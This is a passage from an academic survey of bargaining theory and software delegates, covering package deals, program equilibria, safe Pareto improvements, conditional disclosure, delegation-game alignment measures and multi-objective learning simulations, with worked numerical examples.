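Separate ownership of complements can help the parties reach an efficient agreement. Suppose two firms each own one of two patents. One patent alone is worth at most 2 to either firm, but the pair is worth between 10 and 20, drawn uniformly and independently for each firm. Both patents should go to the firm that values the pair more. The firms can agree to submit sealed bids, with the higher bidder getting both patents and paying its bid to the other. It is an equilibrium for a firm that values the pair at v to bid (v + 5)/3, so the firm with the higher value wins. A firm can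 also guarantee itself at least v/2 by bidding v/2, because it either wins and gains v/2 after paying its bid, or loses and receives a bid of at least v/2. Since v/2 is at least 5 and refusing to take part is worth at most 2, both firms are willing to join.

If one firm owned both patents, it could get a value of up to 20 by refusing to trade. The efficient procedure would never split the pair, so the firms would in effect be trading a single good, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem would return.

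When two assets are substitutes, a party that owns both may be eager to sell one and keep the other, especially if owning both is a burden, as with licences that each impose compliance costs. Figueroa and Skreta allow the pair to be worth less to a party than one of the assets alone, and note that this assumption matters for some of their results. If the two assets are identical, so that one number describes a party's values, efficiency is never possible when one party starts with both.

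These results apply more directly to sales of assets than to contract terms. They assume that the parties can pay each other, that each party's values are independent of the other's, and that whoever sets the payments knows the distributions of those values.

### Package deals and separate deals

*A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* favours package deals because they prevent the parties from testing each other issue by issue. When the parties know each other's weights, package deals have the simpler advantage of letting each side concede on the issues that matter least to it. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, in *On Efficient Procedures for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, compare three procedures for agents with deadlines: settling all issues as a package, settling groups of issues simultaneously but independently, and settling the groups one after another.

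In their example, A values three issues at 1, 2 and 3, and B values them at 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A makes the first offer. If B rejects it, the value of every issue halves and B makes a final offer, in which it can take everything. B can therefore get half of 1.75, or 0.875, by rejecting, so A has to offer that much. In a package deal, A gives B 7/8 of issue 1, where A gives up the least utility for each unit B gains, and keeps the rest, which is worth 5.125 to A. If the third issue is settled separately from the first two, A has to give B three quarters of issue 1 and half of issue 3. B still gets 0.875, but A gets only 3.75.

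| Procedure | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| All three issues as a package | 5.125 | 0.875 |
| Issues 1 and 2 together, issue 3 separately | 3.75 | 0.875 |

The package is a Pareto improvement, but the whole gain goes to A. Fatima and colleagues argue more generally that the package is at least as good for both sides as the simultaneous procedure, which is better than the sequential one because groups of issues settled later lose value in the meantime. They extend the analysis to agents that are uncertain about each other's deadlines. But to find the concession that loses it the least, A compares the two sides' weights on each issue, so it has to know B's. When they are hidden, A can offer a choice of bundles, as Alice does with her rugs.

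Negotiating over a package can leave one side worse off when weights are hidden. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (2026) studies a seller who offers many goods to a buyer with privately known values and can negotiate over them jointly or separately. As the loss from delay shrinks toward zero and the number of goods grows fast enough, the total surplus per good approaches the same maximum under both procedures. The buyer's gain per good approaches the average value minus the lowest possible value under separate negotiations, but falls to zero under joint negotiation. If values average 6 and the lowest possible value is 2, the buyer keeps about 4 per good with separate negotiations and almost nothing with a joint one.

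The seller can ask for nearly the full value of a large bundle because the buyer's average value per good is easy to predict, even though the value of each good is not. In the rug negotiations, by contrast, the parties take turns making offers, so both keep a substantial share of a known surplus. A buyer's delegate should therefore find out who may make offers before it agrees to discuss everything together.

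In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) compared package deals with separate deals in an experiment where people bargained through computers. Pairs negotiated over three items, and on average half of the items offered a gain from trade. Participants could make, accept and reject offers in any order. In some sessions they could name a price for any combination of items, and in others only for single items. The experiment also varied whether participants knew nothing about the surplus, only the total, or both the total and which items they should trade.

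Knowing only the total produced nearly the same outcomes as complete information when participants could bundle items, but nearly the same outcomes as no information when they could not. Without bundling, participants who knew the total also reached fewer agreements than those told nothing. This supports the theoretical claim that a known total helps only if the parties can make offers on bundles.

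The theory's prediction of full efficiency was less accurate. Better information raised agreement rates when the surplus was small but could lower them when it was large, because participants delayed in the hope of a better share or disagreed about whether an equal split was fair. They also tended to negotiate single items before bundles, although an early deal on an easy item leaves less to trade. Successful pairs usually took turns making offers, with each new offer closing about half of the gap between their latest demands. Language models may not share these habits, so the results on fairness and delay may not apply to them.

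### What the results require

The results differ in what someone has to know about the parties' utility functions, whether the parties can pay each other, and whether the issues must be independent, which can mean two things. Values are statistically independent if knowing a party's value for one issue reveals nothing about its value for another. Utility is additive if the worth of a deal on one issue does not depend on what the parties agree on the others. The quota requires both conditions, while Jackson and colleagues' theorem on known surplus requires neither. Statistical independence is, however, one way the total surplus can become predictable.

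Only the theorem on known surplus and the package deals of Fatima and colleagues work without the probabilities of different utility functions, and each requires other knowledge instead. Delegates of firms that have never dealt with each other can probably get a rough estimate of the total surplus more easily than they can learn the other side's weights.

| Result | What someone must know about utilities | Money transfers | Independence across issues |
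|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem | Both parties know the distributions of cost and value | Yes | Does not apply (one issue) |
| Linear equilibrium of the double auction | Both parties know the distributions, but the auctioneer need not | Yes | Does not apply (one issue) |
| Pratt and Zeckhauser | Both parties know the possible utility functions and their probabilities | No | Not required |
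| Quota on reports | The designer knows how often each value occurs | Not required | Required |
| Known total surplus (Jackson and colleagues) | Both parties know the total and each other's cost of delay | Yes, but not required for approximate efficiency with many issues | Not required |
| Figueroa and Skreta | Whoever sets the payments knows the distributions | Yes | Not required |
| Package deals (Fatima and colleagues) | Each party knows the other's weights | No | Utility must be additive |

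## Proofs about delegates that can commit or disclose conditionally

Parties lose surplus in bargaining partly because they can lie about their priorities and cannot easily prove that they will keep a promise. Software delegates could ease both problems. A delegate can show its code to the other side, which can then see what the delegate will do in every case. This also commits the delegate, because it will run the code it has shown. A delegate can also disclose or commit conditionally. For example, it can reveal a delivery deadline only to a program that has committed not to raise its price in response. However, most proofs about such delegates assume that all parties already know each other's utility functions.

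### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied one-shot games in which each player submits a program and a computer runs them all. A program can choose an action, and it can also read the other programs as text. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit this program:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

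With the payoffs used earlier, two copies of the program cooperate and each player gets −1. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets −2 at best, so neither gains by switching. The pair of copies is a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs instead of actions.

The same method works in any finite game. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it, even if it responds as well as it can:

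vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Tennenholtz proves that players can reach, in a program equilibrium, any combination of mixed strategies that gives each of them at least their threat point. The program lists each player's agreed strategy and a punishment for each player whose program text differs.

Cooperation is therefore possible but not guaranteed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game is also a program equilibrium, because players can submit programs that ignore each other and always take the equilibrium action. If both players submit "always defect", for example, neither gains by switching to another program. Tennenholtz's program is also brittle, since it defects against a program that behaves identically but has an extra space in its text.

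Programs can compare their texts without knowing the players' utilities, but choosing an agreement that will hold requires knowing them. For example, a commuter with a weight of 0.9 on cost can always take the train, which is worth −7.5, so no threat can keep that commuter in a shared taxi worth −10. An agreement holds whatever the weights are only if the programs form an ideal equilibrium, in which no player can improve any objective by deviating.

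### Safe Pareto improvements

In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone expects mutual defection by default, so mutual cooperation is clearly an improvement, but in many bargaining games nobody can predict the default. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider principals who trust their delegates to play well but cannot put probabilities on what the delegates will do. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as default play would have, whatever that play would have been.

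The main example is the Demand Game, in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each can demand it or refrain, and each can send an army or only its leader.

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, leader | Refrain, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
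| **Refrain, leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so by default the delegates consider only the first two actions. If both demand the desert, they fight a war and each country loses 3.

The principals can make this clash harmless. They first forbid armies, which leaves the four outcomes in the lower right of the table. They then instruct the delegates to treat a clash between leaders as worth −3 to each side, although it is really worth 1. The delegates now face the same values as in the armed game, so if they would have gone to war there, they will now both send leaders with demands, and each country will get 1 instead of −3. Every other outcome is worth the same as before.

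The false value of −3 is essential. If the delegates used the true value of 1, demanding would always be better than refraining, so both would demand. Each country would then get 1 for certain, which is worse for a country that would have won the desert unopposed and received 2.

Suppose, for example, that the delegates would have played the symmetric equilibrium, in which each demands with probability 1/4. They would go to war one time in sixteen, and each country would average 0.75. The new instructions raise that average to 1. The principals can be sure they won't lose from the change without knowing these probabilities.

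The argument rests on two assumptions about how delegates play. First, they never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and deleting such actions does not affect their play. Second, they play equivalent games in the same way, where two games are equivalent if they differ only in the names of the actions and in the zero point and unit of each player's utility. People often coordinate on whichever option stands out, so names could matter, but Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any such context belongs in the description of the game. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that delegates have no interests of their own.

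Neither country should disarm its delegate unless the other does the same. Each country can therefore submit a program that plays the new game if the other's program is analogous and otherwise demands the desert with an army. A country that submits any other kind of program gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe improvement can be achieved in a program equilibrium of this kind if default play gives each principal at least its threat point.

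Insisting on safety can rule out agreements that would be better on average. In another of their examples, the delegates reach (4, 0) or (0, 4) by default, and the principals could instead agree on (3, 3). If the two default outcomes are equally likely, the agreement raises each principal's average payoff from 2 to 3. But it is not safe, because the principal who would have received 4 loses 1.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the method to someone who decides which game others will play. For example, the operator of a negotiating platform could sometimes show that one set of rules is better than another without predicting which equilibrium users would reach.

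### Safe improvements when weights are hidden

The principals in the Demand Game can check that the new game is equivalent to the old one because they know each other's utilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe instructions that need less information. The delegates first choose symbolic actions, as if they were playing the original game. If these actions clash, the delegates carry out a better outcome that the principals chose in advance. For example, two firms could agree to sign a standard contract whenever their delegates would have broken off talks. The firms need not know each other's weights if both are sure that each prefers the standard contract to no contract.

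Each firm does need to know that the other's delegate still fears a breakdown as much as before. A firm would gain by secretly telling its delegate that a breakdown is now harmless, because the delegate would then hold out for more. To rule this out, the other firm would have to inspect the delegate's utility function, which would reveal the hidden weights.

Agreements that change the players' real payoffs avoid this problem. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, in which player 2 has an extra action, Concede. Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0, so player 2 would never choose it by default. But the players can use it to create value that they then share. Before acting, each player announces Dare or Swerve, and both have already committed to respond to the announcements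 as follows.

| Announcements | Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 4 |

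Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The new game is therefore equivalent to the original, no outcome is worse for anyone, and the delegates can pursue their principals' true interests. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) also builds safe improvements from commitments that others can verify afterwards. Others can verify a payment in this way, but not a private attitude to conflict.

In experiments with randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing side payments made safe improvements much more common. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on their announcements, safe improvements exist in almost every game where the players' interests are not exactly opposed.

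Linear utility suggests one way to extend these agreements to hidden weights, although the paper does not do so. Suppose an agreement moves each of a player's payoff vectors p halfway towards a fixed vector q. If the player's weights are w, its new utility is

w · (½p + ½q) = ½(w · p) + ½(w · q),

which is half its old utility plus a constant. The new game is therefore equivalent to the old one for every possible set of weights. It is also a safe improvement if q is at least as good as every original outcome on every objective. For the pump buyer, q would have to combine the lowest price on offer with the fastest delivery, so such a vector will seldom be attainable. The requirement is weaker if the weights are known to lie within a range, because q then has to be better only for weights in that range.

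### Programs that renegotiate

Principals may disagree about which of several safe improvements is best. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how much of this disagreement programs can resolve themselves. The players in its model have beliefs about each other's programs, but these beliefs may be wrong.

In their example, two delegates schedule a meeting. The principals get payoffs of (3, 1) from the first slot, (1, 3) from the second, (1, 1) from the third and (0, 0) if the delegates fail to agree. If each principal expects the other to give way, both may submit programs that always insist on their favourite slot, so no meeting takes place.

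A renegotiating program contains such a default program but does not have to act on it. It works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If the result is inefficient, it looks for an improvement that both programs accept, and uses the default if there is none. A principal has no reason to avoid renegotiation if it is certain that other programs will not treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate.

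The programs could still fail to agree if each proposed a single improvement, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let them propose sets of outcomes. Player 1 might accept (3, 1) and everything that is no better than (3, 1) for either player. Player 2 might do the same with (1, 3). The best outcome in both sets is (1, 1), so the delegates meet in the third slot. Each player could still get 3 from a more accommodating opponent.

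A program must be able to vary the set of outcomes it accepts according to the program it faces. If player 1's program always accepted (1, 1), the rule for choosing among outcomes that both programs accept might pick (1, 1) even when the opponent would have accepted something better for player 1. Player 1 can avoid this by accepting (1, 1) only with programs against which it would otherwise do worse.

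The main theorem concerns the *Pareto meet minimum*, each player's lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes. In the scheduling game, the efficient slots pay (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the minimum is 1 for each player. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players weakly prefer programs that secure this minimum if they are certain that opponents will not punish them for adding the necessary outcomes to their sets. They also prove that players cannot count on more, because players with some beliefs stop at the minimum.

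In many negotiations, that guaranteed minimum is no better than having no deal. When two parties can divide every issue in any proportion, an outcome where either one takes everything is efficient, so the lowest efficient payoff for each is zero. The guarantee is valuable when every efficient outcome gives both sides something, as when they choose between meeting times.

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players know each other's payoffs and leave private information to future work. Part of the method seems likely to work without that knowledge. If each program lists only outcomes that its own principal prefers to the default, any outcome on both lists benefits both principals. But the programs cannot calculate the Pareto meet minimum without knowing which outcomes are efficient, and that depends on both principals' weights. The lists also reveal information about priorities, which an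 opponent could use to shorten its own list.

### Revealing a secret on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, analyse hidden information. In their example, two countries are negotiating over territory, and the first does not know whether the second has a strong army. If the first thinks the second is probably weak, it will offer less than a strong country would accept, and a strong country will fight. A strong country could prevent this by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. The first country would then attack that point, although it would not risk an attack on a guess. The second country therefore refuses the inspection, and war follows.

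This is an exception to the well-known result in economics that parties who can prove good news about themselves usually do so, because others assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Disclosure fails here because it exposes the country to exploitation. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a similar problem in which one party, on learning the other's private information, would set terms that the other is only just willing to accept. A pump buyer has this problem if it can prove its urgency only by showing the supplier a production schedule.

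DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure depend on the other side's commitments. Each player chooses a device that reveals their secret to another player only if the other player has chosen the agreed device. The agreed devices then carry out a plan based on everyone's true information. If one player uses a different device, the others share their secrets with each other but not with that player, whom they punish. In the war example, the second country would admit inspectors only if the first had bound itself to a settlement and to not exploiting the weak point.

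They prove that players can reach any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, including fully efficient ones, under these conditions:

- The players share a common prior over one another's possible types, and know the payoffs of each type.
- Each player can prove its type. It may stay silent, but it cannot present false evidence.
- Devices can condition on one another and on a shared random signal.
- Every type of every player expects at least as much from the agreement as it could get by deviating and facing punishment from players whose secrets it does not know.

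The agreement does not have to make honesty each player's best choice, because nobody can lie. This removes the obstacle behind the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose the buyer and seller from the double auction could prove their value and cost. Their devices could reveal these numbers only to each other and trade at the midpoint whenever the value exceeds the cost. The parties would capture the whole average surplus of 1/6, instead of 9/64, without a subsidy. No buyer or seller would do worse than by refusing to trade.

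### Whether anyone can prove a preference

The theorem allows a player's type to be its utility function, so in principle it covers hidden weights. Verification is the difficult condition to meet, because inspectors cannot observe a firm's weight on delivery time the way they can count tanks.

A delegate's code can show which utility function the delegate maximises, but not whether that function matches the principal's own priorities. In the earlier example with two issues, A valued them at 8 and 2 and gained by reporting 3 and 7 to a mediator. A could instead build a delegate that uses 3 and 7, then let B read all its code. The code would accurately describe the delegate but mislead B about A's priorities. A neutral intermediary could keep the weights from the other side, but would find them just as hard to check.

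Firms can prove some of the facts behind their preferences. An order book, a stock count or a penalty clause in a customer contract would be good evidence that late delivery of pumps is expensive. Such documents could narrow the range of plausible weights, which may be enough for some agreements. They would be much less useful for proving tastes, such as how much a traveller minds changing trains.

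*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton described the abilities in their model as beyond the systems of 2023, and presented the theorem as an upper limit on what transparent agents could achieve. The proofs require that a reader of a delegate's code can work out what it will do in every case, but the code and parameters of a large neural network do not make this possible.

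### When delegates have the wrong priorities

These agreements help principals only if their delegates pursue the right goals. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates two sources of failure. A delegate may serve its own principal badly, and delegates that serve their principals well may still cooperate badly with each other. In a delegation game, the delegates act, the outcomes affect the principals, and each group has its own set of utilities.

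In one example, two self-driving cars each choose a motorway, worth 6 to a car, or a seafront road, worth 2. If both choose the same route, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the seafront. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. They would average 4 if they used different roads. If the passengers share the cars' preferences, this loss is purely a failure of cooperation. If a passenger prefers the sea view, the car has also failed to act on its passenger's preferences.

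Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each between 0 and 1:

- *Individual alignment* compares a delegate's preferences with its principal's.
- *Individual capability* measures how close a delegate comes to its best reply.
- *Collective alignment* measures how similar the delegates' preferences are to one another.
- *Collective capability* measures how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best total outcome the delegates close.

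They calculate individual alignment after removing differences in the zero point and scale of the two utility functions. With the version used in their experiments, this reduces to

alignment = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the principal's and the delegate's utilities across outcomes. Suppose two objectives vary independently and by the same amount. If the principal's weights are (0.7, 0.3), a delegate with weights (0.65, 0.35) has an alignment of 0.96, while one with the weights reversed has 0.63.

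Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average utility can fall below its maximum. If the delegates' utilities have the same relative scale as the principals', the bound is

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)].

The first term is the loss from misalignment. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of delegate i, m̂ᵢ is the size of its principal's utilities, n is the number of principals and K is a constant. The second term is the loss from mistakes and poor cooperation. CC is collective capability, w* is the delegates' best average utility, w₀ is their average in the worst equilibrium, w_ε is the worst average once they make mistakes, and r converts their utilities to the principals' scale. For two perfectly aligned cars that make no mistakes but do not cooperate at all, the bound is 4 − 3 = 1, which is exactly what the passengers lose.

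Even perfect delegates may not maximise the principals' total utility. Suppose each car ranks the outcomes as its passenger does, but the first passenger's utilities are twice its car's. The cars' total utility is the same whichever of them gets the motorway. If the first car gets it, the passengers' utilities are 12 and 2, an average of 7. If the second car gets it, they are 4 and 6, an average of 5. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, but the cars have no reason to prefer the first. Delegates that maximise a total therefore need to know how strongly each principal feels, as well as the weights that determine each principal's ranking.

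Sourbut and colleagues define their measures for a known game, then estimate them from samples of outcomes in 100 random games of each size. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, but the samples included the principals' own utilities, which an outsider may not have. A principal can test its own delegate's alignment by rating a sample of possible contracts and comparing its ratings with the delegate's, without having to show either set to the other side.

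## Simulations of learning agents with several objectives

Researchers use simulations to study whether agents will find an equilibrium, which one they will reach if there are several, and what they will do if none exists. Proving that an equilibrium does or does not exist leaves these questions open. In the simulations, programs play the same game thousands of times and adjust their strategies to the results. In most of them, each agent knows its own utility function but not the other's. The results depend on the game and the learning rule, so they show only possible outcomes.

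### Learning with and without recommendations

In 2020, Rădulescu and colleagues had two agents learn three games, with 100 runs of 10,000 plays each. An agent kept an estimate Q(a) of the average payoff vector from each action a. After playing a and receiving the payoff vector p, it updated the estimate:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + 0.05 · [p − Q(a)].

Each result moved the estimate 5% of the way towards the latest payoff. The agent usually played the mixed strategy with the highest estimated SER, but sometimes explored by choosing at random. The probability of exploring began at 10% and shrank by a thousandth of its value after each play.

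In the (Im)balancing Act game, which has no Nash equilibrium under SER, the agents never settled on a stable pair of strategies. The outcomes they reached most often all had a payoff of (2, 2), which is what player 2 wants.

The researchers then added the recommendations described earlier, which were always middle for player 2 and usually left for player 1. Both agents had to follow them for the first 500 plays and could then choose freely. The agents kept following the recommendations when they evaluated each one separately, but gradually stopped when they averaged payoffs over all of them. Player 2 began to replace middle with right because player 1 was mostly playing left, and the combination of left and right gives payoffs of (2, 2).

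Both results agree with the theory as Rădulescu and colleagues state it. But player 2 kept playing middle in the first case even though, as shown earlier, it could have done better by mixing middle and right. This may be because an agent made only about 100 random choices in the 9,500 free plays, so it had little chance to learn what its other actions were worth. Learners that keep playing the same strategy may do so because they haven't found a better one.

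The second game was the same but without middle, and the mediator recommended each of the four combinations equally often. When the agents evaluated each recommendation separately, they played the combinations about equally often. This does not show that player 2 obeyed, because the frequencies would have been the same if it had ignored the recommendations and tossed a coin for every play. Its utility given each recommendation would then have been 4, instead of the 3 it would get by obeying.

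The third game has several stable or nearly stable outcomes. Players 1 and 2 get utilities of 17 and 4 when both play left, 13 and 6 when both play middle, and 10 and 3 when both play right. Without recommendations, the agents played one of these combinations about 95% of the time by the end, with both playing right the least common. In another setup, a mediator recommended left to both agents half the time and middle to both the other half. The agents followed these recommendations under both ways of averaging, which raised player 1's average utility from 13.98 to 14.99 and player 2's from 4.38 to 5.

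### Predicting what an opponent will do

Without a mediator, an agent can try to predict the other agent's behaviour. *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of doing this in five games, with 30 runs of 3,000 plays for each pairing of methods. The players had the same two utility functions as in the (Im)balancing Act game. In the main experiments, they could see each other's actions and payoffs but not utility functions.

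The simplest agents had no model of the opponent. Others estimated the opponent's policy by counting its actions over 100 interactions in which neither side changed its strategy. If the opponent played left 70 times, the agent assumed it would play left with probability 0.7 and adjusted its own strategy accordingly.

More sophisticated agents anticipated the opponent's next learning step. For example, if the estimated probability that the opponent chooses left rises from 0.60 to 0.64 between two updates, the opponent is probably learning to favour left. Each agent recorded up to 50 of these changes, along with both sides' policies at the time, and fitted a Gaussian process, which estimates a smooth function from a small number of noisy observations. The agent used this function to predict how the opponent would change its policy next, and how that change depended on the agent's own policy.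 It then improved its strategy against the predicted policy instead of the current one.

Both methods model behaviour rather than utility. A buyer's delegate that used them might learn that a supplier usually lowers its price when the buyer holds out on delivery, but not how the supplier weighs price against delivery. That would help the delegate in further negotiations of the same kind, but not in predicting what the supplier would accept on a new term, such as the warranty.

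In two of the games, player 1 prefers that both play left, while player 2 prefers that both play middle. When only one agent reconstructed the other's policy, play shifted towards the outcome that agent preferred. Anticipating the next learning step added little. When both agents anticipated it, or when the opponent had no model, the results were the same as with reconstruction alone. When an agent that anticipated met one that only reconstructed, anticipation clearly helped player 1 in only one game.

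Some of the advantage came from learning faster, because the faster learner in effect commits first and the slower one adapts. In one pairing, player 1 began by playing left, its favourite, but soon switched to middle to match an opponent that had learned faster.

Some agents had full access to each other's utility functions and policies. They reached an equilibrium at least 98% of the time in the three games with equilibria. Agents that used a similar learning method but had to predict the opponent's behaviour from its actions behaved much the same way. In games this small, observing behaviour was almost as useful as knowing the opponent's utility function.

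In the two games without an equilibrium, most pairings ended with the balanced payoffs that player 2 wants. In the (Im)balancing Act game, however, some pairs that anticipated each other settled instead on player 1 mixing left and right about evenly while player 2 played middle. Rădulescu and colleagues describe this as a middle ground because it resembles a correlated equilibrium reached without a mediator. But under SER the payoffs average (2, 2), which is the worst result for player 1 and the best for player 2, so it is not a compromise.

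### Announcing an action in advance

Agents can also tell each other what they are about to do. Röpke and colleagues tested this in five games, with 100 runs of 5,000 plays each. They slightly changed the payoffs of two earlier games in which some outcomes had been only approximate equilibria. The agents took turns as leader and follower. The leader announced something about its next move, which the follower could consider before acting.

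The researchers call this preference communication, but the announcements concern actions, not objectives. A leader might announce "left" without revealing anything about its utility function directly. They compared several forms of communication:

- Cooperative agents announced either their next action or the probabilities of all their actions. Each agent had to use the same policy as leader and follower, which made it harder to exploit the other: a policy that took advantage of the opponent while following would be exposed when the agent next had to lead.
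- Self-interested agents announced their next action, but learned one policy for leading and a separate reply to each possible announcement.
- Agents in a further experiment learned whether to make an announcement at all.

Announcements helped cooperative agents settle on a strategy sooner. Self-interested agents could cycle among several strategies, because each leader steers play towards the outcome it likes best. Suppose both playing left gives (4, 1) and both playing middle gives (3, 2). Player 1 announces left when it leads, player 2 announces middle when it leads, and the follower's best response is to match. The payoffs then average (3.5, 1.5), which is worth 14.5 to player 1 and 5.25 to player 2. Each gets more than it would if the other's favourite were played every time.

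When the agents could choose whether to communicate, both cooperative and self-interested agents learned to do so, though how often they communicated depended on the game and on how fast they learned. Making an announcement can therefore be worthwhile even for an agent that cares only about its own utility. But the leaders always had to follow through on what they announced, so the results do not show what happens if leaders can bluff.

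Averaging such simulations over many runs can hide instability. When agents played games with no equilibrium and could not communicate, the average utility over 100 runs looked stable, but in each run the agents kept cycling through strategies in response to each other. The cycles were at different stages in different runs, so they cancelled out in the average.

### Training before the weights are known

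More recent simulations use games that last many steps, where an agent has to discover which strategies are possible before it can weigh them. Lin and colleagues tested a simple version of their two-phase algorithm, which explores before anyone supplies the weights, in four environments with two agents and two objectives. Each environment contains a valuable option that random exploration rarely finds. In one, two predators can catch small prey nearby or search for a stag worth ten times as much. Two others involve traffic lights at neighbouring junctions and a race for resources, and the fourth involves bargaining.

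In the negotiation environment, the agents make low, medium or high demands in each of 30 rounds. Higher demands bring more material gain, and similar demands bring better cooperation, but two high demands reduce both. An agent that makes low demands for 12 rounds in a row earns a reputation. From then on, both agents receive (2.5, 4) whenever it makes a low demand.

Building a reputation lowers an agent's payoff at first. For an agent with equal weights whose opponent always demands medium, demanding high is worth 2.25 per round, while demanding low is worth 1.25 for the first 12 rounds and 3.25 for the remaining 18. Over all 30 rounds, always demanding low yields 73.5 and always demanding high yields 67.5. An agent that chooses at random has about one chance in 530,000 of demanding low in any given 12 rounds, so it is unlikely to discover that demanding low eventually yields more.

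All the agents trained for 8,000 episodes. The two-phase agents spent the first 2,000 seeking unfamiliar situations and ignoring their payoffs. Lin and colleagues compared them with agents that explored at random in this phase, agents trained only with equal weights, and agents trained with random weights and no separate exploration phase. A fourth group also trained with random weights but received a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions.

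The researchers trained each method ten times with different random seeds and tested each result on 60 pairs of weights. For each pair, they searched for the largest gain either agent could make by changing only its own strategy. The table shows the average of these gains, so lower numbers mean the agents were closer to an equilibrium. In the easy versions, which used five seeds, the researchers made the valuable option much easier to reach. For example, building a reputation in the negotiation took two rounds instead of 12.

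| Environment | Two-phase | Other four methods | Two-phase, easy version | Other four methods, easy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 10.5 | 25.5–26.3 | 6.8 | 1.7–6.7 |
| Traffic lights | 7.1 | 13.7–14.2 | 0.1 | 0.1–7.0 |
| Resource race | 3.1 | 15.5–18.9 | 4.8 | 2.2–14.0 |
| Negotiation | 5.8 | 18.5–20.6 | 0.7 | 0.5–1.3 |

In the original negotiation, the two-phase agents also had the highest average utility, 77.9 compared with about 60 to 62 for the others. They reached the profitable rounds in 48% of training episodes, while no other method did so in more than 0.4%. In the easy version, every method found these rounds and the advantage disappeared. The two-phase agents had done better because they discovered that a reputation was possible, not because they handled unknown weights better.

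In the negotiation, the other methods' large gaps mostly reflect better strategies that both agents missed, rather than one agent exploiting the other. When one of their agents switched to its best alternative strategy, the other agent's utility also rose by about 12 to 16.

The theorem requires someone to supply both agents' weights, but in the simulations each agent acted on its own weights and had trained against opponents whose weights varied at random. This setup is closer to a negotiation with hidden priorities. Part of the remaining gap may arise because an agent cannot adapt to the opponent it meets. The true gaps may be larger than those in the table, since the search tried only one newly trained strategy and a few fixed ones for each agent.

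Lin and colleagues also tested a neural-network version in two more complex environments, where it achieved higher average utility than two existing methods. They did not measure how close those agents were to an equilibrium.

### Acting on weights other than one's own

The agents above try to maximise their true utility at every step. In *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games*, Asadollahi, Hawkins and Hale (2026) study a player that can do better by acting as if it had different priorities. They test this player in a game where two people each choose a concert, Bach (B) or Stravinsky (S). Both want to go together, but the player prefers Bach and the opponent prefers Stravinsky.

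Each outcome has a payoff vector with four entries. The player cares only about the first two, which it weights equally, and the opponent cares only about the last two. The table also shows what each outcome would be worth to the player under the false weights (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which give negative value to everything the opponent wants.

| Player, opponent | Payoff vector | Player's true utility | Opponent's utility | Player's utility under false weights |
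|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, B | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| B, S | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S, B | (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S, S | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0.71 | 1.41 | −0.5 |

The player does best to match the opponent under its true weights, but under the false weights B (Bach) is better whatever the opponent does. If the player acts on the false weights for long enough, an opponent that learns from its own payoffs will find that it gets a payoff only when it also plays B. They then settle on Bach, the player's favourite outcome under its true weights.

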